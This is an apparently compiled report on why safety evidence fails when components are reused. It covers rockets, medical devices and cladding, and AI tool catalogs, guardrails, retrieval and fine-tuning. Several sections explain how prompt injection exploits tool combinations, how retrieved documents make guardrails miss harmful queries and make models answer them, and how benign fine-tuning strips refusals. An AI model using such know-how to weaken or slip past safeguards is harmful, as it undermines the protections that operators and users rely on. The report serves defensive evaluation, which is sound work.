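A reviewer might try to examine every combination before approving it. A catalog of 50 tools has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. The table is based on half an hour per review and a 40-hour week.

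| What the reviewer examines | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 50 | 25 hours |
| Pairs | 1,225 | 15 weeks |
| Triples | 19,600 | Nearly 5 years |
| Every set of two or more | About 1.1 quadrillion | Longer than the age of the universe |

Adding one more tool creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples. An update to an existing tool reopens all 49 of its pairs.

Small risks also add up over many combinations. Xie and colleagues give the chance that at least one of N paths causes harm as 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the average risk of each path. If each of the 1,225 pairs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 11.5%. This is only a rough guide because it treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't.

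A reviewer only has to check the tools that are installed together, rather than every combination in the catalog. If the complaints assistant has six tools, the reviewer can check those six as one set. Spera proves that every subset of a safe set is safe, because adding a capability never takes another one away. If all six tools together can't reach anything forbidden, no smaller group of them can either, so one check covers their 15 pairs, their 20 triples and every larger group.

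Even if all 15 pairs are safe, the set of six may still be unsafe, because some dangers arise only when three conditions are met together. The best-known example is what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An outsider who wants to steal data by planting instructions needs all three. A single tool can meet more than one of these conditions. The complaints office's mailbox server meets the first two, because strangers' emails arrive alongside private ones.

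Checking the installed set is also fast. Wang and colleagues built a checker that compares a new skill with those already installed and reports any forbidden combination that the new skill would complete. It took less than a millisecond per installation. After a change, the method in Spera's follow-up updates only the conclusions that the change affects.

Tools have to be checked together when a team chooses them or when an agent loads them. The check has to cover everything the agent can use, including tools that came with the program and never passed through the catalog. The catalog's owner can't replace this check by testing all 50 tools in advance as one set. If the full set passed, every selection from it would be safe, but it will almost certainly fail, because any useful catalog contains something that reads files and something that uses the network.

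The result is only as good as the capability labels and the list of forbidden combinations. SkillReact's labels came from a word search, which is too unreliable a basis for blocking anything. When Wang and colleagues compared them with a language model's labels for 50 skills, the two agreed on which skills could read files barely more often than chance. An owner of 50 tools could do much better by having a person label each one, which takes 50 judgements instead of the 1,225 needed to review every pair.

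Even accurate labels show only what an agent could do. The complaints assistant has to read private mail and write reports that other people will see, so a strict check would flag its normal work every day. The leaks in MCPHunt came from similarly ordinary combinations. Someone would have to accept the combination and then control what passes through it, for example by limiting which folders the assistant can write to.

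Software can also check each action just before the agent carries it out, when the request and the data are both known. Zhang and colleagues tested such a check on agents with skills. It cut the rate of unsafe actions by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents still did better on ordinary tasks than agents without skills.

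## Why have certified or proven components failed in new settings?

A sound component can also cause harm when a team moves it to a setting its reviewers never considered. AI catalogs are too young to have much of a record of such failures, but investigators have thoroughly studied accidents involving rockets, medical machines and buildings. In each of the three accidents below, people relied on evidence that held only under certain conditions, and nobody checked whether those conditions still applied.

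### A navigation unit from a slower rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The unit's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

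The accident happened in six steps:

1. Before launch, the unit ran an alignment routine to find the direction of gravity and true north.
2. The routine kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything.
3. One of those results depended on horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit format, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767.
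4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the result became too large to convert, which caused an error.
5. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.
6. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the sudden turn tore the rocket apart.

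To use invented numbers, a result that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 might have reached 50,000 on Ariane 5. The software handled the result correctly on every Ariane 4 flight but could not handle a number as large as 50,000.

The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or far below the maximum. That was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4. But the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The assumption that the rocket would fly like an Ariane 4 was hard for outside reviewers to find among the project's many documents.

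The backup didn't help because it had the same hardware and software as the active unit. A duplicate protects against random faults, such as a broken chip, but a design error affects both copies. An office that ran the same approved guardrail twice would have a similar problem.

The alignment routine did not need to be running. On earlier Ariane rockets, it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, a feature crews had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature. The project kept the routine so that Ariane 5 would share software with the earlier rockets, presumably because engineers were reluctant to change something that worked. That caution is often sensible, but here it left an unnecessary function running in conditions its designers had not considered. The board's first recommendation was that no software function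 should run during flight unless the rocket needs it.

Two tests could have exposed the fault. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals based on Ariane 5's predicted flight. The project could also have included the real units in its simulations of the whole flight. It had planned to, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

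On Ariane 501, a unit's approval helped to justify leaving it out of the system test, which is what critics of component catalogs fear. The Inquiry Board accepted that the project's reasons for the omission were technically valid, including real difficulties with the precision of the simulation. But it saw a definite risk in treating the unit as "validated by qualification on its own, or by previous use on Ariane 4". After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

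A written statement of the unit's limits might have been enough to prevent the failure. The board thought it would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory, and that such statements should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

### Software that had always had a safety net

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, some of whom died. Only 11 of the machines were in use, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

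AECL had earlier worked with a French company on two machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that stop the beam if the machine is set up dangerously. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and chose not to duplicate all the interlocks. A single programmer developed that software from the Therac-6's, and it also included some routines from the Therac-20.

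The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner link to the Therac-25 deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks had prevented injuries, so nobody recognised the error until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about its software and interlocks together, and it no longer applied when AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without all of the interlocks.

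Ariane's engineers had analysed the dangerous variable, so they could have stated the limit they relied on in a catalog entry. AECL could not have warned about a software error it didn't know existed, but it could have recorded that the routines had only ever run behind hardware interlocks, which would have been a reason to examine them again. Even AECL's basic record-keeping was poor. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

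AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram of how individual failures could lead to an accident. The analysis left out software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification, and apparently considered only hardware failures. The testing was also less extensive than it sounded. The quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use".

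More software testing might still have missed the error, because some of the faults depended on the exact timing of tasks that shared memory, and such faults may appear only rarely. A better check would have been to list every accident that the old interlocks prevented and ask what would prevent each one on the new machine. After the 1987 recall, AECL's design changes included hardware safeguards against software errors.

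Agent tools can lose a safeguard in the same way. A file-editing tool may have a good record in a product where a person approves each change. If a team then uses it in an agent that acts without approval, that record is weak evidence of how safe the tool will be. FINOS's guidance for banks allows such a change at its second tier.

Leveson and Turner challenge the case for catalogs by arguing that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. They add that rewriting software from scratch to get a simple design may be safer in many cases than reusing it. They may be right about machines like the Therac-25, but one series of accidents can't show how often new software would be safer. Their point about systems is easier to accept. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still used hardware backups, software often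 controlled them, so some of today's backups may be less independent than they appear.

### Certificates for different products

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because of the building's cladding, Reynobond 55 PE. Each panel had 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how Arconic, the manufacturer, tested and sold the cladding.

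Arconic sold the material as flat sheets, which a specialist company turned into finished panels. Installers could rivet flat panels to a frame or hang folded panels, called cassettes, on hidden rails. The tower had cassettes. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body, had issued a certificate for the finished panels in 2008. In April 2014, Arconic gave a copy to Harley, the cladding contractor, to support using the panels on the tower. Harley passed it to the main contractor and the architects.

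Even an accurate certificate for a panel can't show that a whole wall is safe. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that foam insulation behind the panels, and perhaps parts of the window surrounds, also contributed to the fire. Someone who relied on the panel's certificate to judge the wall could have been honestly mistaken. The right check would have been a fire test of the planned wall, with the same panels, insulation and gaps.

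But this was not simply a case of customers misreading a good certificate. Arconic had used test results from products that differed from the one it was selling:

- In 1997, a laboratory tested Reynobond 160 PE, which had a different plastic core and different coatings. The laboratory's report stated that the results applied only to the specimens tested.
- In 2006, Arconic had Reynobond 33 PE tested. A member of its staff later said that the result gave him confidence in Reynobond 55 PE, but the Inquiry found it unlikely that anyone had done the analysis needed to apply it.
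- In July 2006, Arconic's UK sales representative told colleagues in an email that the company had supplied certificates that did not apply to the products sold, to see if that would keep customers happy.

Arconic also had test results for Reynobond 55 PE itself, which a French laboratory tested in December 2004 both as a riveted panel and as a cassette. The Inquiry concluded that these results showed clearly how the product would react to fire, and that Arconic knew it could not rely on tests of other products to market this one.

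Honest mistakes and misleading certificates need different remedies. A written condition of use helps an honest buyer, who can compare it with the planned use. It gives little protection against a supplier who misrepresents the evidence, because the supplier decides what the buyer sees. To guard against that, a catalog's owner needs to get the original reports directly from the laboratory, including those for tests that went badly. Customers of an AI vendor that chooses which evaluation results to publish are in a similar position, even if every published result is true.

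A second reviewer doesn't help if both reviewers rely on the same document, because both reviews can then fail for the same reason, as Ariane's two navigation units did. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors, also certified products, including Kingspan K15, an insulation board that already had a BBA certificate, although the tower contained little of it. According to an Inquiry passage on LABC's process, reproduced by the local website Hereford Voice, an inspector agreed to carry out an assessment partly because he knew there would be a second check. The man who did the second-level reviews said he would probably not have looked beyond the BBA certificate.

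### Writing down the assumption

One sentence could have stated each missing condition of use, though people who knew enough to write it were harder to find in some cases than in others.

| Component | Condition of use that was missing | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane navigation unit | Horizontal speed stays within Ariane 4's range while the alignment routine runs | The engineers who chose which variables to protect |
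| Therac software | Independent hardware interlocks remain in place | Anyone who knew where the software had run before, even without knowing about the error |
| Reynobond 55 PE | Fire results apply only to the core, coating and panel form tested, and do not cover a whole wall | Arconic, which had test reports for the different products |

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted reviewers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about its equipment and check each one against the equipment's stated limits. It also wanted reviews to consider the substance of arguments, not just confirm that the checks had been done. The second request matters for catalogs because a completed form can look like proof of a thorough review.

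Nobody can list every condition a component depends on. It's much easier to record where the component has run, which safeguards surrounded it and what range of inputs reviewers tested. A later team can compare that record with its own plans, even if the original reviewers did not foresee which difference would matter. For the Therac-25, such a record would have been more useful than a list of known faults, because the dangerous fault wasn't known.

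### How often does reuse go wrong?

These three accidents show how reuse can fail, but not how often. Governments hold inquiries when rockets explode and people die, but they rarely investigate the many reused components that work. The accidents also don't show that a new design would have been safer. Completely new navigation software for Ariane 5 would have had no flight record, and it might have contained worse errors.

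Estimating a failure rate requires a list of all approvals, including those after which nothing went wrong. Such a list exists for medical devices in the United States. Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. This usually requires a description of the device and laboratory tests, but no clinical trial. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, normally need premarket approval instead, which requires a clinical trial.

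The 510(k) route reuses evidence more than parts. Approving a new mail server for a catalog because it closely resembles one already listed would be a similar shortcut. Both assume that the earlier product was safe and that the differences don't matter.

Clearing a device because it resembles an older one, called its predicate, can be a weak foundation, because the predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling something older. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 meshes, each with more than 100 later devices whose clearance could be traced back to it. Two had been on sale before the current system began, and six had no public summary of their evidence. Summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving the results, and none presented clinical data. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues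 that gaps in evidence can pass along chains of AI devices in the same way.

Several studies have counted recalls across whole groups of devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed devices that came to market by either route between 2008 and 2017. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) did the same for plastic surgery devices. Two other studies covered AI-enabled devices, most of which help doctors read scans: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Class I in the table is the FDA's most serious type of recall, for faults that could well cause serious harm or death.

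| Source | Devices | Number | Any recall | Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and colleagues | 510(k), 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Dubin and colleagues | Premarket approval, 2008–2017 | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 510(k), plastic surgery, 2008–2023 | 3,194 | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | AI-enabled, to 2024 | 950 | 6.3% | Not reported |
| Ren and colleagues | AI-enabled, to August 2024 | 903 | 4.8% | Not reported |

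Dubin and colleagues followed devices approved by similarity through the 510(k) process for 2 to 12 years. About nine in ten had no recall, and fewer than one in a hundred had a Class I recall. Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm, because a manufacturer may recall a device that has hurt nobody, and a harmful fault may go unnoticed. The AI devices have lower recall rates than 510(k) devices as a whole, but many are recent and have had less time for problems to emerge.

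After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that devices approved by the stricter route, premarket approval, had 2.7 times the risk of any recall and 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall as devices approved by similarity. Devices go through premarket approval because they are high-risk, and regulators watch them more closely afterwards, so the higher recall rate doesn't mean that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. A fair test would compare similar devices approved by the two routes, but such pairs are hard to find because the FDA sorts devices by risk. The data therefore give a failure rate for approval by similarity but can't show whether fresh evidence would have lowered it.

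### Devices based on recalled predecessors

Problems with a predicate are a warning sign for the devices that follow it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), in *JAMA*, examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the 156 devices, 104 later served as predicates for 265 other devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

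The study started with devices that had already failed, so the 44.1% isn't a failure rate. Dubin and colleagues criticise that approach in earlier research. But the researchers also made a fairer comparison between devices whose predicates had Class I recalls and matched devices whose predicates did not. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40), which is a large difference even at the low end of the interval.

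The FDA's rules allow new devices to be cleared on the basis of recalled predicates. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the newer devices were cleared. A ban on recalled predicates would help in those cases, but in the others a reviewer would have found no recall to object to. When a predicate is recalled, checking every device whose clearance relied on it could help in more cases. A catalog can do the same if it records which approvals relied on which earlier ones.

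A larger study found a weaker link. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, from the same issue of *JAMA*, covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 11.4% had a Class I or Class II recall. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8) than devices whose predicates had none, but only 0.8% of devices were in this group. The smaller study counted only the most serious recalls and did not require the predicate's recall to be ongoing. Both studies found more recalls among devices with recalled predicates, but the size of the effect depends heavily on which recalls are counted.

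The larger study also found slightly more recalls among devices that cited more predicates. This may be because a device with several predicates combines features that no single predicate had, so nobody has tested them together. The study can't confirm this, because complicated devices may both cite more predicates and fail more often. Devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, which is some evidence that a longer track record helps.

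The FDA's 2023 draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device*, advises manufacturers to choose predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. It would not be binding even if finalized, and the FDA's agenda for future guidance lists it as "Under Construction".

### What AI device recalls add

AI-enabled medical devices are the closest match to the components in an AI catalog, but the evidence about them is thinner. Lee and colleagues matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Of those recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. One would expect early recalls if approval missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use. However, the recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so a few devices with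 many recalls could strongly affect that percentage.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, specialty and year of clearance. They relied on public documents, so some of these devices may have had unpublished tests. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push companies to launch too quickly. Large companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

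Ren and colleagues tried to repeat the finding about clinical evidence with a different method. At first sight, it holds up.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold gap mostly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether the device was software alone or included hardware. Devices with no information about a study then had an estimated 1.39 times the risk of recall, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so the true effect could be zero. Ren and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting an association as evidence if it has at least an 80% probability of being real. Both teams started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so the second study is not fully independent of the first. Clinical testing probably reduces recalls, but 43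 recalled devices are too few to show by how much.

Another result from Ren and colleagues is closer to the Ariane problem. They found reports of usage problems, which include failing to use a device as its manufacturer expected, for 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Devices with such reports had an estimated 3.3 times the risk of recall, though the plausible range is very wide, from 0.97 to 10.71. They suggest that these problems may arise when hospitals use a device in situations unlike the ones it was developed for. They did not test that explanation, and poor training or a confusing screen could produce the same reports.

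Stricter approval may not be enough to predict which devices will fail. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on 193 high-risk devices that went through premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. Most characteristics that regulators could see beforehand, including features of the clinical trials, were not significantly associated with later recalls. With so few devices, the study could easily have missed moderate effects. The researchers nevertheless conclude that regulators need to monitor devices closely once they are in wider use.

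## Do AI safety filters and vendor models keep working when they are moved?

A much smaller change than Ariane's new rocket can put an AI component in an unfamiliar setting. Adding a few encyclopedia paragraphs to a prompt can change what some safety filters flag.

### How guardrails work

Most guardrails are language models trained only to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Developers collect examples, label them under a written policy, and train a model to reproduce the labels. Meta made its Llama Guard models roughly this way. Teams can also skip the training and give a general model the policy along with each item to judge. An input guardrail checks the user's request, while an output guardrail checks the main model's answer in the context of the request.

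A guardrail sits outside the main model, so a team can add it to a finished system without retraining anything and use the same one in many products. Teams are probably more tempted to reuse it without retesting than any other component, because its failures are hard to notice. When it misses harmful text, it returns "safe", just as it does for harmless text.

A guardrail's training examples may look nothing like the text in its new job. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that general models were significantly better than existing guard models at judging long records of agents' tool use, perhaps because many guard models were trained on single prompts or short chats. In a test in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the prompt injections in an agent benchmark, with about the same rate of false alarms. The complaints office wants a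 guardrail to screen mail for planted instructions, so the 54% figure is more relevant. The guardrail's policy may not fit the new job either. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) points out that an agent deleting emails without permission may not count as unsafe under a policy about harmful content.

### Harmless documents change a guardrail's verdicts

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to give a model information that it didn't learn in training. A search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. If someone in the complaints office asks whether a broken kettle is under warranty, the system might fetch five paragraphs of warranty policy.

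In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether retrieved passages affect guardrails. They used three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models prompted to act as guardrails. Each input guardrail judged 6,795 harmful queries twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages found by keyword search. For the output guardrails, eight models wrote 54,179 answers, and each guardrail judged each answer with and without the passages attached to the query.

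The main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = items whose label changes ÷ items tested

A flip occurs when adding the passages changes a guardrail's label for a query, from unsafe to safe or from safe to unsafe. The flip rate therefore measures consistency, not accuracy.

| | Input guardrails | Output guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
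| Flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

She and colleagues report that the share of harmful queries missed rose by 7.3 percentage points, which is 730 out of 10,000. At a flip rate of 10.9%, about 1,090 labels would change, so a net increase of 730 misses means about 910 queries newly missed and 180 newly caught. Applying the average 72% share of flips that went from right to wrong would give 785 newly missed and 305 newly caught, a net increase of only 480 misses. This estimate is too low because the 72% is a simple average across guardrails, and the guardrail with the most flips also had the highest share of bad ones.

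That guardrail was Llama Guard 4, the newest of the three Llama Guards. Its flip rate was 24%, and about nine in ten flips went from right to wrong. Of the 10,000 queries, it would miss about 2,160 that it had caught before and catch about 240 that it had missed. For output guardrails, 10,000 answers would produce about 840 flips, roughly 540 of them from right to wrong. The 540 figure is rougher because the researchers checked only 30 flips per guardrail.

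The ranking also depended on whether the filters were checking inputs or outputs. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on inputs and the highest on outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the least consistent Llama Guard model on inputs and the most consistent on outputs. A buyer would therefore need a catalog entry to specify whether a filter was tested on inputs, outputs or both, not only that it was "tested with retrieved documents."

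False alarms fell on safe queries. She and colleagues ran 1,569 harmless queries that sound alarming, and the input guardrails changed their classification of about 14% of them. Only a third of those changes were from right to wrong. Wikipedia text seems to push guardrails towards "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss more harmful queries. An office that monitored only false alarms would conclude that its guardrail had improved. Since most real queries are harmless, the guardrail's overall accuracy might even rise while it missed more of the harmful ones.

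One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and a different search method reduced but did not eliminate them. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. That is a small gain for a filter that runs on every prompt and response, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) notes that the cost of each call matters in that setting. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips produced wrong verdicts.

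A simpler fix for some systems is to run the input guardrail on the user's question before the search adds anything. That works if the guardrail is meant to check what users ask for. It doesn't help the complaints office, whose guardrail has to check strangers' emails, which can be long. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guardrails on long inputs and found that two failed completely, while some others missed harmful text in the middle. Two performed well, so a buyer who tests several guardrails on long text may find one that works.

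### The same documents can weaken the main model

Retrieval can also make the main model more likely to answer harmful questions. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia passages. Eight gave markedly more unsafe answers with the passages. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Unsafe passages explain only part of the rise in the unsafe rate. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and the rate rose for most models even on those sets alone.

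| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

One model used a document on how to counter climate change denial to write a misleading speech promoting denial. Models also added harmful details from their own training, even when told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely covers requests to summarise sources, and that models therefore treat a harmful question as a routine summary. Gemma's low rate is less reassuring because Gemma was poor at using documents and often failed to answer harmless questions too.

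A newer study, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), confirms only part of this. It tested five open models with documents that were on the topic of a harmful question but didn't answer it. Three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 became slightly less safe and Qwen-2.5 clearly less safe. Every model was safest with random documents, so longer prompts alone don't explain the problem. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful answer. Those documents also came from Wikipedia, so documents from a reputable source can still make a model less safe.

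Neither study tested a current frontier model, and the two strongest models in An and colleagues' test differed greatly. The evidence supports testing the model an office plans to use more than any general estimate of the risk.

When a system relies on a guardrail to catch the main model's mistakes, the same passages can make the model more likely to give a harmful answer and the guardrail more likely to pass it. Engineers would then underestimate the risk if they multiplied the two failure rates measured without documents.

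### Harmless training can undo refusals

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, such as the complaints office's past replies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this could weaken a model's safety training even when the examples were harmless and the user had no bad intentions.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took models that refused almost every harmful request and trained them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the models then gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of harmful requests. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so a team that tested only the model's subject knowledge could easily have missed the rise in unsafe answers.

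The models still recognised harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues measured the signals in each layer of one model, the signal to refuse remained after fine-tuning, but the signal to comply had become stronger by the last layers. This helps explain why the damage was easy to reverse. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without retraining. LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, prevented much of the early damage but protected less well as the training data grew.

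Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training on ordinary harmless data weakened safety comparatively little in their tests.

Researchers also disagree about whether choosing training data carefully helps. *DataShield* (2026) scores each example by how far it pushes a model towards compliance. Models became safer than the originals after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. But Guo and colleagues found that examples chosen to interfere least with safety training did about as much damage as random ones. The two studies used different scoring methods, so both results may be right, but a team can't assume that filtering its data will prevent the damage.

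For a catalog, a fine-tuned model is a new component, even if it keeps the approved name. A cryptographic hash would show that the weights had changed, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeTune* that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage to safety. Some of the repairs in their software library take seconds if the developer has suitable reference models. They warn that a higher refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is safe, because it may have started refusing harmless requests too.

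### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

The longest record of a vendor's AI model moving between workplaces comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. In 2018, Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which gives each patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. In 2021, researchers published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate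 than claimed*, staff would have had to evaluate eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis.

The gap alone doesn't show that the model got worse when it moved. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that wasn't clinically meaningful. Epic replied that the model still helped clinicians intervene early and that hospital administrators could see its full formula, MedCity News (2021) reported.

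In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later showed how much the results depend on which predictions are counted. They tested the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only that choice.

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
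| Those before any sign that clinicians had begun to respond | 0.47 |

The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability probably came from doctors who already suspected an infection. The last row is the relevant one for a hospital that wants early warnings, and it shows that the model did no better than chance.

Performance also varied by location. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The review's combined estimate for the sepsis model was 0.65, well below Epic's range. But Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. Some vendor figures are therefore accurate at other sites, but a buyer can't tell which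 ones from the figures alone.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but the study can't show how much of the gain came from local tuning.

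Even the improved model needed different alert thresholds in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

Epic also advises ignoring the model's scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. That rule left 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory without a usable score in time, but 30.1% at Michigan. The study excluded those patients, so its AUROC figures don't count them as failures.

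Old versions can stay in use long after a better one appears. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### What a local test would have found

Small tests would have exposed most of these problems. The table applies the published results to sample sizes that a single organisation could manage.

| Component | Local test | Expected result | Main work |
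|---|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail with retrieval | 1,000 harmful queries, with and without local documents | About 109 changed labels | Reading the 109 cases |
| Llama-3-8B with retrieval | 200 harmful questions, with and without documents | Unsafe answers rise from about 1 to 18 | Judging 400 answers |
| Model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples | 200 harmful questions, before and after | Unsafe answers rise from almost none to about 171 in the worst case | Judging 400 answers |
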